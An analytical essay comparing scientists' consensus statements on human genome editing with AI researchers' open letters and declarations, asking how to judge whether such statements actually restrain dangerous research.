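# Do scientists' consensus statements constrain dangerous research? Genome editing and artificial intelligence compared

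## What a scientific consensus statement is and how to test its effect

In a scientific consensus statement, a group of experts publicly states a shared position, such as that a line of research should wait, stop or stay within limits. The statement has no legal force of its own. Since 2015, geneticists, doctors and ethicists have issued a series of statements on human genome editing, the deliberate alteration of DNA in human cells. Artificial intelligence researchers have signed several since 2023 on the dangers of their own field. Genome editing shows why it is hard to tell whether such statements change what anyone does.

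In December 2015 the committee that organised an international summit in Washington concluded, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with editing embryos, eggs or sperm to produce children. In November 2018 the organisers of a second summit, in Hong Kong, learned as they arrived that He Jiankui, a researcher from Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls. His experiment makes the 2015 statement look like a failure, but what countries have done since then looks more like success. None has approved the practice, and as of November 2026 none has a law that explicitly permits it, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

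David Baltimore, who chaired the Hong Kong summit, called the experiment that produced the first gene-edited babies evidence of "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community", according to the National Academies' *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019). Robin Lovell-Badge chaired the third summit, in London in 2023. Some time later, in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, he and Baltimore knew of no further attempts to make edited babies, but were "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint". Their reluctance is sensible, because to credit the statements they would have to know what would have happened without them (the counterfactual).

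### The terms in both fields

Somatic editing changes DNA in body cells, such as blood stem cells or eye cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the change. Doctors already use it. In 2025 a customised set of editing molecules cured a baby of a potentially lethal genetic disorder (The Irish Times, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, 2026). Treated patients can still pass the original mutation to their children (KSL, *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*).

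Germline editing research means editing human embryos, eggs, sperm or their precursors in the laboratory, with no pregnancy intended. In April 2015 a Chinese team published an attempt to repair the gene behind beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, in embryos that could not have developed into a child. The 2015 committee endorsed laboratory work of this kind, under legal and ethical oversight. Baylis (2016) explained in *Human Gene Editing* that the Chinese experiment and a project the British embryo regulator approved in February 2016 therefore both counted as legitimate.

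Heritable genome editing uses the same cells and tools as germline editing research, but the embryo is transferred to a womb to start a pregnancy, so that the child can pass the change on. A laboratory that keeps to the 2015 conclusion may therefore look like one that is preparing to break it until quite late. Older documents often use "germline editing" for both activities. The 2015 committee called the heritable kind "clinical use of germline editing".

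Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the boundary moves whenever a company trains a better one. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks. A breach is harder to define in AI than in genome editing because no event in AI development is as clear-cut as an embryo transfer. AI companies have tried to supply their own markers in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt.

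Statements in both fields also differ in what they ask for. A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. A red line is an act or capability that a declaration says must never be allowed, whatever the benefit.

### Who issues a statement, and for whom

The 2015 summit statement was the conclusion of 12 named people. News reports often attribute such statements to "scientists", which overstates their backing. The National Academies had appointed the 12 as an ad hoc committee to organise a meeting, to be followed by a brief written summary. Baylis (2016), one of the 12, counted ten scientists and two bioethicists. Six members worked in the United States and the other six in Britain, China, Canada and Germany.

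The participants did not vote. *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* (Darnovsky, 2015) says the summit was not designed to reach consensus among them, and *More Questions than Answers at Gene Editing Summit* (Poston, 2015) describes agreement as "far from achieved". The host academies did not adopt the statement as their own either. Their presidents thanked the organisers for "their thoughtful concluding statement" in a separate message, which appears in the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015). The procedure had changed little by 2023. Some 400 people attended that year's London summit, and towards its end they received the finished statement by email while Lovell-Badge read it aloud, according to Biopolitical Times' *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit*.

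Outsiders nonetheless took the 2015 text as a promise on behalf of all scientists, although the twelve people who wrote it could not bind everyone who owned the equipment. After the twins' birth, the *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) complained that the 2015 text had been meant to reassure the public that scientists could regulate themselves.

National academies carry more institutional weight because governments consult them, but they also work through committees, and a new committee can reach a different view. In February 2017, a committee of the two American academies that had co-hosted the first summit concluded that clinical trials of heritable editing should be permitted for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. This left anyone looking to the academies for guidance with two positions to choose from. Baylis (2017), in *Human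 germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, called the change an about-face and observed that most members of the 2017 committee had not signed the 2015 statement.

A professional society has more authority in one respect, because it can write a code of conduct for its members and sometimes expel those who ignore it. But it has no authority over people who never joined.

Open letters, whose signatories speak for themselves, are the usual form of statement in AI. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), as did Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Later letters also had signatories from well outside the field. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge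 International Agreement* (2025) reports that former heads of state signed the call for red lines. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence. Strictly speaking, these are only partly consensus statements, since many of the signatories are not experts on AI.

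*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, came from employees of the AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta a day after publication, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was among them. A chief executive who signs can change what a large company does the next day, whereas no member of the 2015 summit committee had that kind of power over a fertility clinic in another country. But if a chief executive signs and then carries on as before, this shows that signing required no sacrifice.

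### Four questions

Four questions help to separate a statement that had an effect from one that merely preceded events its signatories liked.

1. Did the change come after the statement?
2. Do those who changed cite it?
3. Did compliance cost them anything they wanted?
4. What happened to those who broke it?

The 2015 statement cannot have caused laws that were passed before it, and the committee itself noted that many nations already banned germline modification. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey of national policies, found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, but that total does not show how many of the 75 acted after 2015. Even a law passed after the statement may have had another cause. In July 2026, Japan's parliament passed a law to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill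 to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reported. The law came more than ten years after the first summit, but it also came nearly eight years after the gene-edited twins were born, and legislators may have been reacting to that scandal.

Citation helps to tell such causes apart. A regulator, funder or researcher who names a statement as a reason has at least read it, and borrowed wording is nearly as good as evidence. *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'* quotes a Chinese guideline that allows clinical research to be considered only once "broad social consensus is reached" and people have weighed the risks, benefits and alternatives. The 2015 committee had set the same conditions in almost the same words. But officials who have already decided on a ban, perhaps because of the twins, will look for respectable language to justify it. And a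 scientist who quietly drops a project because colleagues would disapprove leaves no citation.

People readily agree to give up what they never wanted, so a test of a statement's effect should consider how much they lose by obeying it. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious single-gene disorder can test embryos from in vitro fertilisation and choose an unaffected one instead of using editing. When both parents carry cystic fibrosis, each conception has a 75% chance of producing a child without the disease, as Wits University explains, so there will usually be embryos to choose from. Only in exceptionally rare cases would every embryo inherit a disorder. Nearly all fertility doctors therefore gave up very little by obeying the 2015 statement. An AI company that stops training larger models gives up revenue and falls behind its competitors, so its restraint should count as stronger evidence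 of a statement's effect than a clinic's.

Whether a statement is binding can be judged by what happens to people who break it, since a rule is binding when someone has the power and the will to penalize violations. Summit committees have little such power. They can condemn a colleague in public, as Baltimore did in Hong Kong, but Baltimore and Lovell-Badge concede that the committees cannot monitor research worldwide. Legal scholars class such statements as soft law, meaning norms without legal force, and *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* says they are weak because they depend on countries to adopt them and on institutions willing to carry them out. When someone was penalized, it therefore matters who imposed the penalty and under what rule. The scientists' statement had a considerable effect if journals and employers turned someone away because of it, but it may have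 had none if a court applied a law that already existed.

The answers to these questions can't be added into a score, because some are stronger evidence than others. The tests of timing and citation are easy to pass, and a statement that passes only those two may have done no more than supply introductory wording for later documents. A case would be much harder to explain away if people gave up something valuable, named the statement as their reason, and saw someone who defected suffer for it.

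### Why "nobody did it" can prove little

Compliance alone does not show that a consensus statement had an effect. Suppose two hundred astronomers declare in 2030 that nobody should ever move a large asteroid, and by 2040 nobody has. If no space agency had an engine that could move one, nobody would have done so even without the declaration.

Now suppose a suitable engine comes on the market in 2041 and six agencies can afford it. Without a declaration, each would have a 30% chance of trying within ten years, independently of the others, so the chance that none tries is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If the declaration works and cuts each agency's chance to 5%, the chance that none tries rises to 0.95⁶, or about 74%. A decade without an attempt is then about six times as likely if the declaration works as if it does not, so observing one is evidence that it works. Before 2041, the chance of no attempt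 was 100% on either assumption, so observing none was not evidence for either.

By the same arithmetic, a single violation is weak evidence about whether a declaration works. The chance that exactly one of the six agencies tries is about 30% without any declaration and about 23% with one that works, so one breach barely distinguishes between the two cases. Much depends on how many were able and tempted to try, and nobody has that number for heritable editing in 2018. One scientist went ahead, but perhaps ten others were tempted and decided against it, or perhaps there were no others.

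Heritable editing falls somewhere between the two halves of the example. The Shenzhen experiment showed, in the words of Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, the "relative ease" of doing it, "albeit very badly". Researchers cannot yet do it well because they cannot reliably rule out unintended changes or confirm that an edit has reached every relevant cell of an embryo without destroying the embryo, as Wits University reported in November 2026. A doctor who wanted a healthy child has therefore had good reason to hold back, whatever any committee wrote. Someone who mainly wanted to be first has not had that reason, so the years since 2015 have been a fair test of whether consensus statements restrain such people. The test may soon apply to more people, since The Irish Times reported in June 2026 on embryo research with a newer editing technique that may make engineered embryos possible.

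In AI, whether a statement's effect can be tested depends on what it asks for. Companies have been able to train larger models throughout the period, so their response to a call to slow down is evidence of whether it had an effect. Developers could not yet build superintelligence, so the fact that nobody had built it a year after the call for its prohibition is not evidence that they listened.

### The main statements by date

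Genome editing:

- 3 December 2015: statement of the organising committee of the first international summit, Washington.
- February 2017: report of a committee of the US National Academies, *Human Genome Editing: Science, Ethics, and Governance*.
- 28 November 2018: National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), Hong Kong.
- March 2019: call by 18 scientists and ethicists, in the journal *Nature*, for a moratorium on heritable editing.
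- 2020: report of the US academies and the Royal Society, *Heritable Human Genome Editing*.
- 2021: governance framework from an expert committee of the World Health Organization.
- 8 March 2023: Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), London.

Artificial intelligence:

- March 2023: open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
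- 30 May 2023: statement on extinction risk, from the Center for AI Safety.
- 22 September 2025: Global Call for AI Red Lines.
- 22 October 2025: statement on superintelligence, from the Future of Life Institute.
- 28 July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*, from employees of AI companies.

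## How the wording of the genome editing statements changed

All three summit committees concluded that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Between 2015 and 2023, they changed their conditions for allowing it, especially the role the public would play.

| | Washington, December 2015 | Hong Kong, November 2018 | London, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on heritable editing | "irresponsible" to proceed "unless and until" two conditions hold | "irresponsible at this time" | "unacceptable at this time" |
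| Conditions for proceeding | Safety and efficacy issues resolved; "broad societal consensus" on the proposed use; regulatory oversight | Risks addressed; strict independent oversight; compelling medical need; no reasonable alternative; long-term follow-up; attention to societal effects | At a minimum: reasonable standards of safety and efficacy; legal sanction; rigorous oversight |
| Who decides that the conditions hold | Nobody named; each nation regulates at home, with advice from an international forum | Nobody named; the committee expected policies to differ between jurisdictions | Nobody named; "legally sanctioned" points to each country's lawmakers and regulators |
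| What the committee endorsed | Laboratory research, including on embryos that nobody will use for a pregnancy; somatic treatment under existing rules | Somatic trials; work on a "translational pathway" towards trials of heritable editing | Germline editing research; research on making eggs and sperm from stem cells; somatic treatment |
| Next step | Revisit the question regularly | Define the pathway | Continue the public and policy debate |

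### From "unless and until" to "at this time"

The 2015 committee tied its verdict to conditions, so the passage of time alone could not change it. A footnote in the text that the National Academies published defined "clinical use" to include clinical research, which meant that a doctor could not get around the verdict by calling the first edited pregnancy an experiment.

In Hong Kong the organisers wrote that heritable editing "remains irresponsible at this time". Their summary of the 2015 conclusion was not quite accurate. According to the 2018 text, as the National Academies published it, the earlier committee had called clinical use irresponsible "at that time". The 2015 conclusion has no such qualification, and the summary omits both of the conditions it set. Five of the 14 members of the 2018 committee had signed the 2015 text. Seven original members did not return, including Françoise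 Baylis, Paul Berg and Eric Lander, who all later criticised the summit wording.

A phrase like "at this time" can stay in a policy for decades. In April 1985, three members of an American working group on gene therapy drafted a sentence committing the group and its parent committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, not to consider germline proposals "at present". Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021), in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, traced the sentence through its revisions and found it almost unchanged in 2019, when the parent committee lost its oversight role. In 2015 the NIH's director, Francis Collins, quoted it as a reason to oppose editing human embryos. But unlike the summit committees, the NIH committee reviewed research proposals, so its refusal closed off a route that researchers might have used.

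The London committee replaced "irresponsible" with "unacceptable". The Royal Society's published text gives no reason for the change, and the committee wrote "remains unacceptable", as if the word had not changed. A doctor looking for permission would not have found it in either word.

### What happened to "broad societal consensus"

Under the 2015 wording, public disagreement was enough to rule out heritable editing even if scientists had made it safe. But the committee did not say whose society "broad societal consensus" referred to, how broad the agreement had to be or who would measure it. It specified only that the agreement must concern "the proposed application", so public approval for editing to prevent a fatal disease would not have covered editing to make children taller.

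Few other organisations adopted the summit's condition of societal consensus. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, classified 61 statements and reports on germline editing issued from 2015 to early 2018, and found that 48 encouraged public input but only five, including the summit statement, encouraged societal consensus. California's state stem cell agency expressly rejected it. An agency can collect public input and then ignore it, but if consensus is a condition, the agency has to wait until consensus exists.

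The American academies' committee chose input in 2017. Its report, the National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017), would allow trials only after much more research and under ten criteria, including:

- no reasonable alternative;
- a serious disease or condition;
- a gene that researchers have convincingly shown to cause the disease or strongly predispose people to it;
- conversion of that gene only to a version that is common in the population and associated with ordinary health;
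- plans to follow up the children and later generations;
- continued reassessment of benefits and risks, with broad public participation;
- reliable means of preventing the technique's spread to other uses.

The National Academies committee called terms such as "reasonable alternatives" "necessarily vague" and expected societies to interpret them differently. It also thought that opponents might find the criteria strict enough to prevent every trial. Still, it wrote that trials needed caution, "but caution does not mean they must be prohibited". The committee wanted public participation before anyone considered a trial, but its recommendations do not make public opposition decisive.

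In July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, went a little further. According to *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, it concluded that heritable editing "could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances".

By the Hong Kong summit in November 2018, the consensus condition had shrunk to "attention to societal effects". The organisers added that public acceptability would probably vary between jurisdictions and lead to different policies, whereas in 2015 disagreement had been a reason for everyone to wait. They also decided it was time to define a "translational pathway", meaning the steps and standards that lead from laboratory work to clinical trials. According to the National Academies text, the pathway would need standards for laboratory evidence and editing accuracy, checks on practitioners' competence, enforceable rules of professional conduct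 and partnerships with patients.

An international commission set up by the academies then worked out much of the pathway. Its goal, according to the Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020), was to define the criteria and standards that heritable editing would have to meet before anyone considered clinical use. The first of its recommendations, which the International Science Council reproduced, repeats the phrase "unless and until", but only for a technical condition: no one should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until it is clear that researchers can reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. The second asks for "extensive societal dialogue", which need not end in agreement, before a country decides whether to permit clinical use. The summary of the full report, the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome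 Editing* (2020), places some societal considerations outside the commission's charge.

Brokowski classified the 2015 position of the International Society for Stem Cell Research as support for a moratorium. The society's 2016 guidelines put heritable editing in their single category of prohibited research. In 2021 the society split that category in two, as Baylis described in *Heritable human genome editing is 'currently not permitted'*. Heritable editing went into the new category 3A, "currently not permitted", while 3B kept the label "prohibited". The change did not permit any new research, but the boundary between the two categories was unclear, as a letter reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, pointed out. One page of the guidelines described 3A as covering research that was "currently unsafe", without mentioning ethics, while another page cited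 ethics for both categories. Under the first description, better safety data would be enough to move heritable editing out of 3A.

The 2023 statement gave the public a role again, but a weaker one. As one reason for waiting, the London committee said that "societal discussion and policy debate" had not been concluded. A narrow majority can conclude a debate, so this asks for much less than consensus. The committee also did not list public agreement among its conditions for use, although the phrase "at a minimum" leaves room for others. But not every change in 2023 was a further retreat from the 2015 statement. The Royal Society version says that public discussion is important for resolving "whether this technology should be used", a question that the 2018 committee had largely passed over in favour of how to proceed. The 2023 text also drops the "translational pathway" and two of the 2018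 criteria, compelling medical need and the absence of reasonable alternatives, although the committee mentions embryo testing as an alternative in some cases.

### Did the committees relax their position?

Baylis (2017), in *Human germline genome editing*, asked how the two American academies had moved the practice from "irresponsible" to "permissible" in 14 months. Baylis (2021), in *Heritable human genome editing*, extended this criticism to the 2018 summit statement, the 2020 commission and the stem cell guidelines. Baylis argues that the 2018 organisers "eschewed" consensus, and that their call for a pathway, together with the birth of the twins, sped up efforts to bring heritable editing into use. Brokowski reported that the German Ethics Council had noticed a similar shift in opinion before the 2018 summit, from a ban while the risks were unknown to permission "if risks are accurately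 determined".

The committee behind the 2017 report wanted much more research before heritable editing went ahead, so "permissible" is too strong a word for its position. Brokowski's table lists the report among the texts that called heritable editing impermissible for the time being.

The academies answer, in effect, that they were specifying their conditions as the science advanced. The 2015 committee had wanted the question revisited as knowledge grew and societal views evolved, and its successors in Hong Kong cited three years of progress as a reason to define a pathway. This answer is convincing on safety. A regulator cannot apply the phrase "safety issues have been resolved" until someone decides which errors to look for, how to look for them and how many are too many. These details may even make the rule stricter, since an applicant can no longer argue about what it means.

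The answer doesn't work for the consensus condition, because nobody specified what would satisfy it. No later committee proposed a way to measure consensus or an institution to certify it. They asked instead for input, attention or dialogue, which are easier to supply. Research on embryos can show that an edit is accurate, but not that the public wants it made. *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* describes how the 2015 condition had allowed people to ask whether anyone should use the technology at all, while later reports mostly covered the conditions for using it.

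*Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) makes a principled case for dropping the 2015 condition of "broad societal consensus". It argues that the phrase gives the false impression that all of society can take part, when inequality excludes much of the world. It prefers an "informed adaptive consensus" among scientists, clinicians and others directly involved, who would revise it as knowledge changed. This would be quicker to reach, but these are also the people most likely to want the research to continue. The 2015 condition had given outsiders a say to counter that interest, or at least with that effect.

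Baylis's charge is harder to sustain if it means that the academies openly gave up on consensus. In March 2019, less than four months after the Hong Kong summit, the presidents of the two American academies and the Royal Society wrote of the need "to achieve broad societal consensus before making any decisions". Their letter, the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), also announced the commission that would later ask only for dialogue. The presidents kept consensus as a condition in principle, but they gave no one the job of finding out whether it had been met, so it placed almost no constraint on anyone waiting to go ahead.

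### Whether the word "moratorium" changed anything

The presidents were replying to a call in *Nature* by 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries. Lander, then head of the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts, led the group, according to BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, also signed. The group wanted a global moratorium on heritable editing, with exemptions for laboratory research and somatic treatment.

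In *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*, Reints (2019) reported that the group wanted governments to declare publicly that they would not allow clinical use for around five years. The group did not want a permanent ban, and after that period a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries about the wisdom of the plan and made sure that there was "broad societal consensus" at home, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). The 2015 consensus condition had therefore returned within four months of being dropped, but it now applied to the individual country.

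The NIH "strongly agrees that an international moratorium should be put into effect immediately", Collins wrote in a statement quoted in Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019). The academies were more guarded. Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies* counted their letter as support, but the presidents wrote only that they shared the group's concerns. They pointed to the verdicts of 2015, 2017 and 2018, announced their commission, and used the word "moratorium" only to describe what others had asked for. Jennifer Doudna, a CRISPR pioneer who had signed both summit statements, criticised the call, and the Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* defended it against Doudna and others.

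Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, told Science News that there was "no real daylight, only a dictionary" between the *Nature* article and the earlier texts. Charo had co-chaired the 2017 report and sat on the 2018 committee. Berg, one of the article's 18 authors, admitted that the difference was mostly semantic but thought that He Jiankui's experiment had shown the need for more than "clucking at the end of things". If everyone agreed that heritable editing was irresponsible, Berg saw no reason not to say outright that nobody should do it.

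Charo's claim holds for scientists, who must not transfer an edited embryo to a womb under either text. It does not hold for governments. The 2018 committee asked no government to declare anything, whereas Lander's group asked every government for a public pledge and, later, for the three steps. These would have been new duties, but they come from the request and not from the word "moratorium". The duties would have been the same if Lander's group had asked governments to declare heritable editing "irresponsible" for five years and then take the three steps, and the 2018 committee would have added no duties by calling its own verdict a moratorium.

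Governments would have taken on even these duties voluntarily. Kaan and colleagues warn that a moratorium with no way to put it into effect would be "another ineffectual political expression of intent", and that researchers might move to countries with looser rules. Stephan Guttinger, a philosopher of biology, doubted in Science News that anyone would abandon an experiment because "someone said moratorium". The bioengineer Russ Altman was more hopeful and expected that, after the scandal over He Jiankui, researchers who broke a moratorium would find it harder to get shelter. Altman may be right, but the scandal would have had much the same effect whether or not scientists called their position a moratorium.

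Readers have not used the word consistently either:

- In spring 2015 Doudna, Baltimore and others published a letter urging caution. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing* describes it as a call for a temporary moratorium, but in Brokowski's table it does not count as one.
- A commentary reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society treats the 2015 summit verdict as a nonbinding moratorium, which the 2017 report then lifted. Brokowski found no moratorium in the summit text.
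- UNESCO's bioethics committee did use the word in 2015, as *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* records, so the summit organisers had the option of using it too.

Overall, nine of Brokowski's 61 texts favoured some form of moratorium and three expressly rejected one.

A fixed term, unlike "unless and until", may also lead people to assume that editing is permitted again once the term ends. As Kaan and colleagues point out, a moratorium suspends something that is otherwise permitted. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, written about five years after He's announcement, argues against strict criteria for future attempts and refers to a five-year international moratorium that was about to expire, although Lander's group had only proposed one. Where the law already forbids heritable editing, a moratorium adds no protection and may wrongly suggest that the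 ban has an end date.

### The summit and the ten-year call of 2025

The next summit, held by the Global Observatory for Genome Editing from 21 to 23 May 2025, produced no new verdict. Often called the Boston summit, it took place at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in neighbouring Cambridge, according to ASU News' *ASU to co-host international summit on genome editing* (2025). National science academies had organised the first three summits, which concentrated on scientific and technical questions. This time scientific presentations were in the minority, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns*, and most speakers on heritable editing discussed its social consequences and the danger of eugenics.

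The *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement* proposes a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity and sets out four principles for drafting it: begin with human dignity and the common good, reconsider how innovation distributes benefits and risks, widen the range of questions for debate, and rethink the limits of research. A longer version, *A Reset for Bioethics* (Jasanoff, 2025), calls for a new social compact. The summit's organisers were trying to change how people debate questions such as whether and when a clinic may edit an embryo. None of the four principles settles those questions, and the organisers left the London verdict of 2023 unchanged.

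A firmer statement appeared in the journal *Cytotherapy* on 21 May, the day the summit opened (Fierce Biotech, *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*). In it, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include companies, called for a ten-year global moratorium, twice as long as Lander's group had suggested. The three organisations had met scientists, bioethicists and others in Washington that March, according to the Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). ISCT (2025) gave three reasons for the moratorium: too little evidence of safety, few cases in which patients would need heritable editing, and no global ethical consensus.

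The three organisations meant the call to guide national legislatures, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*. It also included practical steps for countries and research institutions, such as stronger regulation, as Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* reported.

Later in 2025, after news reports about companies that hoped to commercialise heritable editing, the three organisations restated their position. They now asked regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone pursuing it outside established ethical and legal frameworks. This went further than the summit committees' requests, because it gave named groups something to refuse. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* also shows that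 the organisations feared such ventures would damage public trust in the whole field, including the somatic treatments their members develop. They give up little under a moratorium on heritable editing, and it may protect their main business.

The restatement made the end date less certain. Heritable editing was now to stay "off-limits" until there was robust governance, a compelling medical justification and proof of safety across generations, including long-term data from several generations of non-human primates. Those conditions may still be unmet in May 2035, when the original ten years run out, and the organisations have not explained whether the restriction would then end. Two of them were still commenting publicly on embryo editing in June 2026, when ISCT listed their remarks on base editing, a technique that had corrected some mutations in human embryos and created others.

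Two months later, Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the call for a moratorium in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. They argued against heritable editing for "at least the next 10 years", which moves the earliest end date to 2036, and wanted the moratorium to last until "society reaches a consensus on its use".

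## What AI researchers' declarations ask for

Geneticists have spent a decade revising their position on one act, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, while AI researchers have never settled on a single act to rule out. Since 2015, AI researchers have signed declarations about weapons, the training of large models, human extinction and superintelligence, asking for something different each time.

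To tell whether someone has broken a declaration, an outsider needs to know what it rules out, whom it addresses, what would lift the limit, how long the limit lasts and how anyone would check. The table compares nine texts on these five points. Seven are open letters, pledges or short statements that anyone eligible could sign. The other two came out of meetings. The Asilomar AI principles are named after the conference centre in California where researchers met in 2017. Scientists from China and elsewhere agreed on the Beijing red lines in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

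| Declaration | Act ruled out | Addressed to | What would lift the limit | Duration | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons letter, July 2015 | Offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control" | Nobody named; only governments could enact the ban | Nothing | Indefinite | Not covered |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | No advanced AI system; some need "strict safety and control measures" | Anyone who develops AI | Not applicable | Indefinite | No mechanism |
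| Autonomous weapons pledge, July 2018 | Taking part in or supporting work on lethal autonomous weapons | The signatories themselves; governments, for laws | Nothing | Indefinite | No mechanism |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs; governments if the labs fail to act | The passage of time | At least six months | "Public and verifiable", with no method given |
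| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | Nobody named | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Five kinds of AI capability or behaviour | Governments and developers | Nothing, but human approval exempts some self-copying and self-improvement | Indefinite | Registration, international audits, proof from developers |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Left to negotiation | Governments | Nothing | Indefinite, with agreement due by the end of 2026 | "Verifiable" lines; organisers suggest an inspection body |
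| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Nobody named | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control; strong public buy-in | Until both conditions hold | Not covered |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None | The US government | Not applicable | Not applicable | Signatories want someone to develop the tools |

Only the pause letter told AI companies to stop, at once, something that they did in the ordinary course of business.

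### Weapons and general principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), signed by more than 34,000 people, calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would cover weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who match set criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. The researchers who signed argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so once one major power pushed ahead, the weapons would spread to every other and eventually to terrorists. But the letter does not define "offensive" or "meaningful", and a general could describe almost any weapon as defensive.

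These researchers gave up very little by signing, since most of them, by their own account, had "no interest in building AI weapons" and feared a public backlash against their field if others did. Three years later, signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* promised that, because laws against these weapons did not yet exist, they themselves would "neither participate in nor support" the weapons' development, manufacture, trade or use. More than 160 organisations, including Google DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals had signed by the day of the announcement, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). A signatory can break such a promise, and a colleague might notice. It is less clear what counts as support, because a company that sells a general-purpose model to a defence ministry may never learn how the ministry uses it.

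The 23 Asilomar principles are much looser. One allows systems that improve or copy themselves, subject to strict controls. Another allows superintelligence "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", a condition that any company would probably claim to meet. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96*, a resolution that reproduces the principles, counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other signatories. One researcher who had attended an earlier conference in the series refused to sign, explaining in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that signing would mean accepting the lack of any principle on transparency about the purpose and means of advanced AI.

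### A pause and a priority

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

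The letter contains no test for "more powerful than GPT-4". A week after publication, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers suggested using the amount of computation in training as a proxy, so that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but they didn't propose a number. The limit also didn't depend on what a model could do. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes that developers stop when tests reveal dangerous abilities, points out that earlier calls for a moratorium were not linked to such tests.

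The conditions for ending the pause were just as loose. The organisers conceded that the reforms they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but they did not make restarting conditional on finishing them. A lab could have waited until late September, restarted without any new protocols and still complied with the letter's main demand.

A footnote in the letter lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics as proof that society can hold back a technology. The germline precedent is weaker than the signatories assumed, because fertility doctors had little to lose by holding back. The organisers' other example, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, is a closer parallel to AI, because scientists there had halted experiments they wanted to do.

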